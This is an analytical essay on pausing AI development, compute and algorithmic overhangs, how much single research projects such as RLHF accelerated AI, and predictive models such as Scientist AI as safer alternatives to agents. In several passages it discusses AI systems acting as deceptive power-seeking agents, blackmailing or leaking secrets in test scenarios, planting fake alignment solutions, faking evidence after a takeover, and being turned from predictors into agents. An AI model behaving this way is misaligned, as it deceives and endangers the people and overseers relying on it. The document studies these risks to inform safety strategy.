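| 12 months | 4× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
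| 60 months | 1,024× | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months, because the lab recovers more than half of the lost time. A five-year pause delays it by three and a half years, but the transition then takes one month instead of 18, leaving people less time to handle it. The chips that Epoch AI counts are accumulating more slowly than the scenario assumes. If compute doubled every nine months, the one-year pause would delay the final milestone by 6.7 months.

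The 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because the first model stays in use for an extra year, but faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. The reduction from faster progress hardly changes with the date of the pause, but the hazard added by waiting rises with the danger of the model the lab has. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8 of 18, and any later pause raises the risk. When Gan stretches the full-speed scenario to 36 months, an immediate pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and the break-even point is month 30.

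The reduction in risk also depends on how steeply danger rises with capability. If the state hazard were the same at every capability level, the pause would add more months of exposure than the faster passage removed.

All of this assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (ζ = 1 in the growth models), so going through the same advances faster leaves their total hazard unchanged. If hazard grows more than proportionally with speed, going faster makes each advance more dangerous. Gan warns that catching up could then add risk, and identifies this as the real worry about overhang.

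If the danger at full speed is held the same, his equations imply that an immediate 12-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe when ζ is below about 1.6 and raises it when ζ is higher. With ζ at 1.5, the faster return adds about 0.13 to the step hazard, and the pause still lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point. With ζ at 2, the faster return adds about 0.29, enough to raise the risk from 75% to about 78%. Without an estimate of ζ, it is unclear whether a real pause would raise or lower the risk.

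If safety research works, speeding up afterwards raises the risk even when ζ is 1, because the lab loses months it could have spent learning. In one version of Gan's scenario, the lab moves its research compute into safety work for a year, then returns half of its compute, which has grown much larger by then, to capability research. The remaining risk is 20%. If the lab instead keeps to its original pace after the pause and gives the spare compute to customers, the risk is 15%. Part of the gap arises because the pause starts six weeks later in the first case.

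### Algorithms in reserve

An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that developers know about but have not yet used at full scale. Unlike chips, methods take up no space, are easy to copy and need no factory. Plan A lets companies keep researching algorithms as long as they publish them, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a company or country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. Some would probably disappoint, since methods that work on small models don't always work on large ones, but nobody could know in advance which ones would.

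Some of this work would continue even under a simple halt. The AI Futures Project considers a rule requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers, so that they can't train models. Their engineers would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data in advance and store it, or learn from their customers' conversations. The group therefore suggests banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data during the restriction.

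Progress in running models gives a partial idea of the pace. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. Part of that gain probably comes from better-designed chips, and the figure doesn't measure progress in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that models trained with a given amount of compute become rapidly more capable over time. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow stronger models every year.

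The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers offer a rough test of what happens when chips are scarce but ideas are not. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for cybersecurity tasks came from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates the overall American lead at 4 to 8 months.

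So a severe shortage of chips has held developers back by months rather than years. But a comparison of two sites does not measure two countries' total compute, and some chips get around the restrictions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. The AI Futures Project also thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and adopting American algorithms. In a mutual pause, there would be no advancing frontier to copy. Because the restrictions are still in place, the Chinese case does not show how fast a developer would advance if it suddenly got all the chips it wanted.

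### Abilities that people have not noticed

A perception overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people think they can do. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, used the idea to defend his earlier work at OpenAI on training models with human ratings, which critics blamed for hastening dangerous AI. He argued that if researchers avoid work that makes models useful, people underestimate AI for longer, so progress is slower at first, then faster and more abrupt when they realise their mistake. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between language models' abilities and the public's idea of them, which he thought would have closed sooner or later anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

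Christiano similarly argued that slowing the growth in spending on training runs now means faster growth later from a lower starting point. He would much rather see transformative AI, the kind that remakes society, arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. A company can multiply a $1 billion budget by ten fairly quickly, but few could do the same with $10 billion.

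He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level. He therefore valued time at that stage far more than time earlier. He did not conclude that slowing down is harmful overall.

The AI company Conjecture replied within weeks in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It mainly objected that no clear line separates removing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. For a few years, only a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick. Once it became public, labs trained their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable. Conjecture concluded that this obscurity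 had slowed progress considerably. It added that extracting every ability from current models as soon as possible is reckless, because nobody can tell in advance which abilities are safe in which model.

The example supports both sides. The delay was real, as Conjecture says, and the quick gain once the news spread fits Christiano's prediction. The two sides still disagree about whether the early months gained were worth more than the later months lost. Christiano's position requires, roughly, that safety research grows more productive with capability and that early knowledge goes out of date, the two conditions that together favoured a later pause in Gan's scenario. Conjecture's position requires early safety work to remain useful.

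Unlike the other two gaps, this one tends to shrink during a pause, as people keep using the models. Under a ban on large training runs, developers can still improve the software that turns a model into an agent, and users can still give it better instructions and records to work from. Cheaper computing also lets a model try many answers and check them against one another. This leaves less of a surprise for when the pause ends, but it also makes existing models more capable in practice, so the monthly hazard of waiting rises even though nobody has trained anything new.

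### Limiting the jump

Governments could stop chips from piling up by capping their production. Forethought proposes banning new computing capacity and new chip factories, then letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Such a cap would keep limiting computing capacity for some time after it ended, because factories and data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major factory upgrade and four to five for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. A ban on training alone would have no such delay, because labs could switch installed chips to training as soon as the rules changed.

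Forethought concedes that capping chips first has a serious drawback, because growth through compute is probably safer than growth through software. With more compute, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in an internal code nobody can follow. Better software is also more likely to leak to secret projects. Forethought is unsure which course is safer but leans towards capping chips first, because governments could relax the cap later if it proved a mistake, whereas few would agree to destroy existing factories and data centres.

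Plan A aims for joint control over the supply of chips, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* considers easy to establish because so few companies can design them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that if production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might also need to ration that hardware or have chipmakers redesign it so that it could not train AI. Plan A also relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that leaving data centres this exposed might tempt a government to strike first.

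Scher and colleagues would also limit progress in algorithms. Their draft agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for those above 10^22, and restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Chipmakers could keep producing chips, but inspectors would track new ones, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The compute overhang would therefore still grow, but under monitoring. They accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

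Another approach is to let the accumulated chips back into research gradually. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on an interview about Plan A, the plan limits growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for compute. For the United States alone, the AI Futures Project suggests starting with a full stop and then requiring companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research. Regulators would adjust the shares as they measured capabilities. Gradual resumption wastes few chips, because customers can use the chips that are off limits to researchers. But auditors have to stay inside the companies after the pause formally ends, and every rise in the research share would be worth a great deal of money. The 2023 opponents doubted that governments would manage a careful exit under that pressure.

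The right precautions depend on the length of the pause. At the current growth rate of chip sales, a six-month halt leaves about 1.6 times as much compute as before, and limiting how much of it may go into research would probably be enough. A cap on chip production is hard to justify for so short a halt because it takes years to work and years to reverse. The case for a cap is much stronger for a halt of five years or more, because the stock of chips could grow so large that the world would depend on nobody ever breaking the research limit.

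## How much one research contribution changes

Few researchers will ever decide whether a company or a country pauses. They decide whether to take on a project, and everyone else carries on regardless. For that choice the comparison fits on one line:

change in risk = (days of acceleration × risk per day) − safety benefit

Days of acceleration are how many days sooner dangerous systems arrive because of the project, after allowing for what others would have done without it. Risk per day is how many percentage points each lost day of preparation adds to the chance of catastrophe. The safety benefit is how many percentage points the project's results take off that chance by making later systems safer, again allowing for what others would have done.

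The AI Futures Project's example, in which pacing cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, allows a rough estimate of how much a day's delay late in development reduces the risk. If the pacing amounts to a year's delay, as Gan assumed, it reduces the risk by 35 percentage points, or about 0.1 point per day. The first day of a delay could in principle reduce the risk much more than the last, but Gan's equations also give about 0.1 point for the first day. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.1-point reduction would mean 8 million fewer expected deaths.

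The value of a day depends heavily on how dangerous the transition is. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Someone who starts from 10% and accepts the rest of the model should value a day at about 0.03 points.

If each day of acceleration adds 0.1 point of risk, a project that brings the transition forward by three days has to make later systems safer by more than 0.3 points to reduce risk overall. The same test can be stated in days of safety research. In Gan's model, the main loss from three days of acceleration is three days of safety research, so the project breaks even if it adds about as much safety knowledge as all the safety researchers in the model produce in three days.

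Many safety projects also speed up AI, so a project's safety benefit relative to that speedup matters more than whether it is labeled "safety". *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that most practical alignment techniques shorten timelines a little and improve the odds of success a little, and that it is a mistake to reduce this to a yes or a no. The essay also warns that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their acquaintances.

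### The dispute over RLHF

The best-documented attempt to put numbers into this calculation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, first on simple tasks and then on language models. He wanted a basic alignment technique in place so that researchers could study how it fails and build better ones. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

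In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess about how much his work on RLHF and early language models accelerated AI. He thinks it probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He estimates that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps cut the time to powerful AI by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.2 to 0.4% of four years is three to six days. He expected safety research in general to have similarly small side effects, because few people do it, they are not trying to accelerate anything, and each extra researcher working at the same time adds less. He also thought a simpler method, training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well as RLHF.

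Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, answered in the comments that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also argued that nobody else would soon have done the same, because a long time had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and the only other lab with an RLHF programme was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

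Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use, spoke directly to the public as an assistant, and arrived when people still underestimated language models. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, that showed real but modest differences. He also objected to Habryka's way of counting, since one could tell a similar story about Google's leadership, the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the release of GPT-3 or Microsoft's money. These influences have to add up to 100% of the variation in AI investment, he wrote, but by Habryka's count they would add up to 100,000%.

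The objection is weaker than it looks, because counterfactual effects can add up to more than 100%. If two founders each could not have started a company without the other, each can truthfully claim the whole company. Christiano himself noticed a second problem with the objection. The typical combined effect of independent influences is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a hundred influences worth $10 billion each produce a typical swing of only $100 billion. An effect of $10 billion for the most successful AI product so far is therefore not absurd. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 to 500 billion and that $50 to 125 billion of it depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that smaller amount.

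Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he wrote that he would probably accept the $10 billion, which came to 2 to 5% of the total. He added that ChatGPT had sped up AI in other ways too. The remaining disagreement was about time:

| Estimate | Acceleration | Added risk at 0.1 point a day |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work in 2017–2020 | a few days | 0.3 to 0.6 points |
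| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.7 to 2.8 points |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 6 to 11 points |

The right-hand column values every lost day at the rate for a late day, which is probably too high for days lost in 2018 or 2022. The rows also measure different things, since RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect (at least half, in Habryka's view) and Christiano's team accounts for only part of RLHF. Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go toward general AI much more directly than most AI spending does, and partly because he thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race.

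A disagreement about how technology develops underlies the numbers. Christiano told Habryka that he puts more weight on fundamentals, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. If fundamentals matter most, cheaper chips and better models would have produced something like ChatGPT before long, and one release only changes the timing. Christiano therefore suggested measuring a release's effect by how many dollars of investment it moved forward, and by how much time. If events are contingent, a release can also change who takes part, an effect that a count of days leaves out. Habryka worried most about this effect because Microsoft and Google seemed to him less careful than the labs then in the lead, and he expected regulation to be harder once both were committed.

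Habryka said that his view would have shifted if RLHF teams at other organisations had formed without Christiano's influence. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose group he believed had built ChatGPT and who he thought would have done something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a viable product, while others thought that Microsoft had done the simpler training badly.

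Habryka also complained of inconsistency. He recalled people defending RLHF work on the grounds that it was unlikely to happen without them, and also on the grounds that it would not speed anything up. An estimate of what any research contribution changes has to allow for what others would have done, for both the benefits and the harms. If another team would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's team added only a year of commercial use and a year of safety use. Christiano accepted that RLHF was bound to come, but he valued having it early so that researchers could start on the next problem.

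This is the weakest part of his defence, by his own account. He had expected more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break problems into parts for human judges, to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. The early start improved safety less than he had planned, though it still gave researchers experience with a working method and realistic examples of its failures.

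### When a small push lasts

In its reply to Christiano, Conjecture made a general argument that small accelerations matter. It said that progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so a slight gain early on has large effects later and could bring the first lethal system significantly closer.

The deadline depends on the horizontal distance between the curves, which is how much earlier each capability level arrives. That distance can stay constant while the vertical gap grows. Suppose capability doubles every year, and a new method makes all systems 1% more capable from now on. Every later level then arrives about five days earlier, whether it was due next year or in ten years. The lead also stays constant if progress speeds itself up, as long as its pace depends only on the level already reached.

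The head start shrinks if progress also depends on chips and staff that would arrive anyway. In Gan's scenario, growth in compute alone doubles the speed of research every year. A day's head start at the beginning is worth only about eight and a half hours when the scenario ends 18 months later, because by then the field does the same work much faster. If research had sped up at this rate since 2018, a three-day head start from that year would be worth about 17 minutes in 2026.

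Rediscovery also limits the gain. Suppose a method makes all AI research 1% faster, and another team would have found it six months later. The field gains 1% of six months in total, or just under two days. Conjecture doubts that rediscovery is usually so quick, because few people worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which stayed obscure for a few years. If rediscovery took three years, the same method would gain the field 11 days.

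Conjecture is right about pushes that attract money or people who would not otherwise have come. A lasting 1% increase in speed gains almost four days every year, so the head start keeps growing. Habryka's account of ChatGPT therefore supports the compounding argument better than the exponential curve does. The head start from a technical improvement that only specialists notice will mostly disappear, while one from a product that persuades two of the world's richest companies to race may last.

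It is uncertain whether AI progress can sustain itself without new chips and staff. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what happens when AI systems automate AI research. In its model, progress then accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. The value of r falls as researchers use up the easy ideas and when many people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. If r is below 1, progress depends more on a growing supply of chips, and the effects of early contributions fade sooner.

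Conjecture's other point still holds. If every safety researcher dismisses a few days of acceleration as negligible, the days add up. Twenty people who each advanced AI by three days would together have advanced it by two months. If all twenty had abstained, they could not have replaced one another, so the discount for work that others would have done anyway is smaller for the group than for any one member. Conjecture wants a higher standard of proof for such work for two further reasons. Money and prestige reward capability research, so people will find arguments for it more easily than against it. And any group can advance capabilities without the agreement of the others, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone.

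### A day in 2018 and a day in 2026

If one discovery in 2018 moved the whole later schedule forward by a day, the world would lose a day with the models of 2018, but each later generation of models would last as long as before. Christiano therefore argued that a week's acceleration at that time did little harm, because people were doing so little work to reduce AI risk in any given week. In Gan's terms, if a month of safety research in 2018 removed only a hundredth as much later hazard as the fitted rate assumes, losing a day added about 0.001 point of risk, and losing Christiano's few days added well under 0.01 point.

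But some preparation advances with time, regardless of what AI can do. If the number of safety researchers grows every year, a transition that comes a day sooner loses the last day of their work, when there are the most of them. It also leaves a day less for laws and treaties that take a fixed number of years to negotiate. For this kind of preparation, speeding up AI by a day in 2018 does nearly as much harm as speeding it up by a day just before the transition. Christiano's low estimate of the harm from early speedups therefore assumes that safety work mostly responds to what models can do. The rush of interest after ChatGPT fits that assumption, but it probably doesn't hold for all preparation.

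A day of delay in 2026 is almost certainly worth more than one in 2018, because safety researchers can learn more from today's models, though those models also make each day of waiting more dangerous. Gan's finding that earlier months of a pause are worth more than later ones doesn't contradict this, because safety research is already productive when his scenario begins.

For someone choosing a project, the rough size of the risk added per day of acceleration matters more than its exact value. A few days of acceleration add several tenths of a percentage point of existential risk at the late rate and a few thousandths at the low one. That difference is larger than the difference between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the acceleration itself.

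### Measured overlap between safety and capability

Nobody has directly measured how much a typical safety project speeds up capabilities. For planning purposes, the AI Futures Project assumes that a company using 25% of its compute for published safety research gets as much capability progress from it as it would from using 5% for capability research. Researchers have measured whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. If they do, much of the apparent safety benefit would have arrived anyway, and a project should not get full credit for it.

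Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 standard tests, then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. Two "alignment" tests, which measure how well models satisfy human preferences, as RLHF trains them to do, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score. Ordinary capability tests had a similar average correlation with one another, 67.5%. The alignment tests' correlation with the amount of compute used in training was about as high. Ren and colleagues found that many other safety tests also tracked capability closely, and that it was hard to guess in advance which ones would. They warned that companies could present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

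Newer results are more mixed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests measured something separate, and models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. One common bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other bias tests, apparently because a model can fail it just by reasoning poorly.

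In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which matter more for loss of control. In one test, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models behaved worse (−0.44 across 21 models), though this relationship weakened when Wang and colleagues added more models.

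On this evidence, more capable models would largely have brought the improvements from projects that help models understand instructions or judge risks, while a project that stops capable agents from blackmailing people is more likely to add safety that progress alone would not. But all three studies compare finished models, so they do not show what any particular technique caused. A technique can also improve safety in a way that greater capability would not and still make products more attractive, as critics say of RLHF.

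### When AI does more of the research

The calculation also changes as AI systems take over research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude wrote a large majority of the company's merged code. This had made its research significantly faster, though the company did not believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do next. Its choice at difficult points in real research sessions matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

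A discovery gives a faster field less of a head start. If AI makes research one and a half times as fast, a finding that would once have saved 24 hours saves 16. Others will also find it sooner. If the wait for a rediscovery falls from six months to six weeks, a method that would have put the field nearly two days ahead puts it less than half a day ahead. However, the hours saved come closer to the dangerous period, and each is probably worth more.

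Limited computing power restricts what an extra researcher can add. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers said that the time it takes to run experiments would hold back progress if AI supplied much more research labour. An extra researcher with an ordinary idea then has to wait for computing power, and running that idea delays someone else's. Someone who reduces the computing power experiments need, or who decides which experiments get it, can still change the pace a good deal.

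Automation may also shift the balance between the two sides of the calculation. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. An AI system can run thousands of experiments to raise a test score, but this advances safety only if the score measures safety well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models before the next replaces it. As models do more of the safety work themselves, each lost day sets that work back further.

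If measurement is the obstacle, one person could still make a large difference by finding a reliable way to score safety work, since AI systems could then do far more of it. Such a score would probably also have commercial uses, because developers would want to train their products against any good measure of whether a model does what people intend. RLHF spread for much the same reason.

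## Predictive models compared with agents

Some researchers who advance AI argue that they are also changing its direction, and that a more capable system of a safer kind can lower the risk even if it arrives sooner. In the best-developed version of this argument, the field would build strong predictive models ("predictors") before strong agents. It might then get much of the benefit of AI with less danger of losing control, and it could use the predictors to prepare for the agents.

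### The order in which technologies arrive

The general strategy is differential technological development. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that people can rarely prevent a feasible and profitable technology, but can affect how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines and diagnostic tests before anything that would help someone make a weapon.

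Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an early example of the strategy: the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack in order to make aggression impractical. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They observe that some technologies reduce the risks of others, while some replace riskier ones, as low-emission energy sources replace coal. A predictive model could do either, by checking an agent's actions or by answering questions that people would otherwise give to an agent.

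The benefit of building the safer technology first depends on how long it arrives before the dangerous one. Suppose strong predictors are due in 24 months and strong agents in 36, and a project brings the predictors forward by six months. If the agents also come six months sooner, the interval is still a year, and the world has lost six months of preparation. If the agents come only two months sooner, the interval grows to 16 months, and the world loses two months of preparation. So a project on prediction lengthens the interval only to the extent that its results do not carry over to agents. For ordinary language models they carry over almost completely, because developers make agents by training predictive models further.

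### Why prediction might be safer

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how to use a predictor safely. It compares a language model to a system that forecasts what a camera will show, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. To forecast that text well, a model needs some representation of the world that produces it. A prompt works as a condition, so given the opening of a document, the model predicts how the document would continue in a world where it existed. Someone who wants a research result could supply the title page of a paper by a capable team, dated some years ahead, and read the model's prediction of the rest.

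Hubinger and colleagues are optimistic about predictive models mainly because prediction is a simple objective. Developers can never be sure that a system trained on one objective ends up pursuing it rather than another that happened to score well in training (the problem of inner alignment). Hubinger and colleagues think this problem is easier for prediction than for any other objective they know of. The predictor they have in mind also makes each forecast as accurate as it can, without choosing early forecasts to make later ones easier, so it would not try to make the world more predictable.

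*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls its approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of large language models. That claim doesn't cover systems far beyond human ability. The paper also lists a deceptive agent seeking power among the things a trained language model might turn out to be, and its plan depends on the model being a predictor instead.

Even a perfect predictor of this kind forecasts observations rather than facts. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work, in which a camera guards a diamond. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the predictor forecasts the same image as if the diamond were still there. Someone who chose actions based on these forecasts might therefore pick one that only made things look good. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this by asking the model to predict the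 work of trustworthy people, rather than using it to plan.

### Three risks of using a strong predictor

The same researchers concede that powerful predictive models would probably bring general AI much closer. Capability researchers could ask a predictor for capability research as easily as safety researchers could ask for safety research. They might not need new research, since it could be enough to train a system to choose actions whose predicted outcomes a predicted human approves of. By the time a predictor could forecast a full solution to AI safety, there would be little time left to use it.

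Hubinger and colleagues divide the danger into three risks, following Lucassen and colleagues. Timeout risk is the chance that the careful team does too little and another developer causes a catastrophe first. Simulation risk is the chance that the team asks the model for too much and it predicts the output of a malign superintelligence. The remaining downside risk covers other ways the team could cause the catastrophe, for example if its supposed predictor is actually a deceptive agent.

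Simulation risk follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a user asks for a 2040 paper that solves AI alignment, and the model assigns a 10% chance to a malign superintelligence existing by then. Assume that such a system would always plant a fake solution, and that without it people would have a 5% chance of finding a real solution. Then the paper is a fake with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%, and an accurate predictor will usually write the fake. If the user instead asks for a result that people would reach half the time, the probability falls to 18%. These numbers are made up, and Hubinger and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to assume that a malign system could always anticipate the request. But in general, the less likely people are to have written a given text, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it.

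A team using a predictive model therefore faces a tradeoff. If it makes only modest requests, it risks running out of time. If it asks for a complete plan to save the world, the model may predict one that a misaligned AI would write. A mutual pause would ease this tradeoff by giving the team more time to work with modest requests. Strong predictors would therefore be most useful if AI development had slowed down, but the usual argument for building them assumes that it won't.

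Modest requests to a predictive model could still help. A model that imitated one safety researcher on their best days would be valuable, because researchers do much better work on good days than on bad ones. A predictor could also provide a warning before a new system is deployed. A forecast that the world will look fine after deployment proves little, since a system that had taken over could fake the evidence. A forecast of obvious ruin is much more believable, and might persuade the system's creators not to deploy it.

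### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, leads a programme motivated by the concern that a model trained to continue human writing may learn to reproduce the writers' goals, including the wish to survive, and their readiness to deceive, along with their knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what people write instead of imitating it.

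Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, goals, and affordances (the means to act on the world), and try to maximise intelligence while restricting the other two. Their proposed system has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. It could also propose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, for people to carry out. They point to protein-structure prediction as evidence that AI can advance science without being an agent.

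Scientist AI, a proposed predictive model, would help scientists, help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligence is possible, and act as a guardrail that checks the actions an agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. Its proponents argue that, unlike today's systems, it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single correct answer that more computing brings closer. If so, a race to build better versions would be less dangerous than the present race. But this argument covers only the system's own behaviour, not what people do with its answers.

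The 2025 paper argues that a theory inside the system is unlikely to contain a hidden agent, because the method prefers short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and elaborate scheming would need many more than ten. The argument is good when applied to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. A real neural network only approximates such a reasoner, and the paper leaves that case open for further research.

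### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal argument about the proposal's central part, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

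Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals. First, developers convert most text into records of who claimed what before training begins. The Predictor then learns that someone made a claim, and estimates separately whether the claim is true. Second, nothing during training rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer who has to forecast the result of his own match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. A system rewarded for accurately forecasting outcomes it could influence would have the same incentive.

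The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that, even behind its guardrail, raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that score equally well in training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small.

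The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 messages for each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw that made the Predictor underrate a whole type of manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors, and the probability of such a flaw might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000.

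They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but experiments alone could not show that R is small. The theorem also defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it excludes hazards that the data don't reveal. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for it.

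LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Until then, the evidence for a Scientist AI consists of arguments about an untested design.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most serious objection is that a safe predictor could be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves described in 2025 how this could happen. If someone feeds the system's answers and new observations back into its next question, it begins to carry information about its situation from one step to the next. An ordinary language model could propose plans, the Predictor could estimate each plan's chance of reaching a goal, and a short program could carry out the best one. Someone who wanted to cause harm could also use the estimates that a guardrail relies on to block the most dangerous actions to choose those actions instead.

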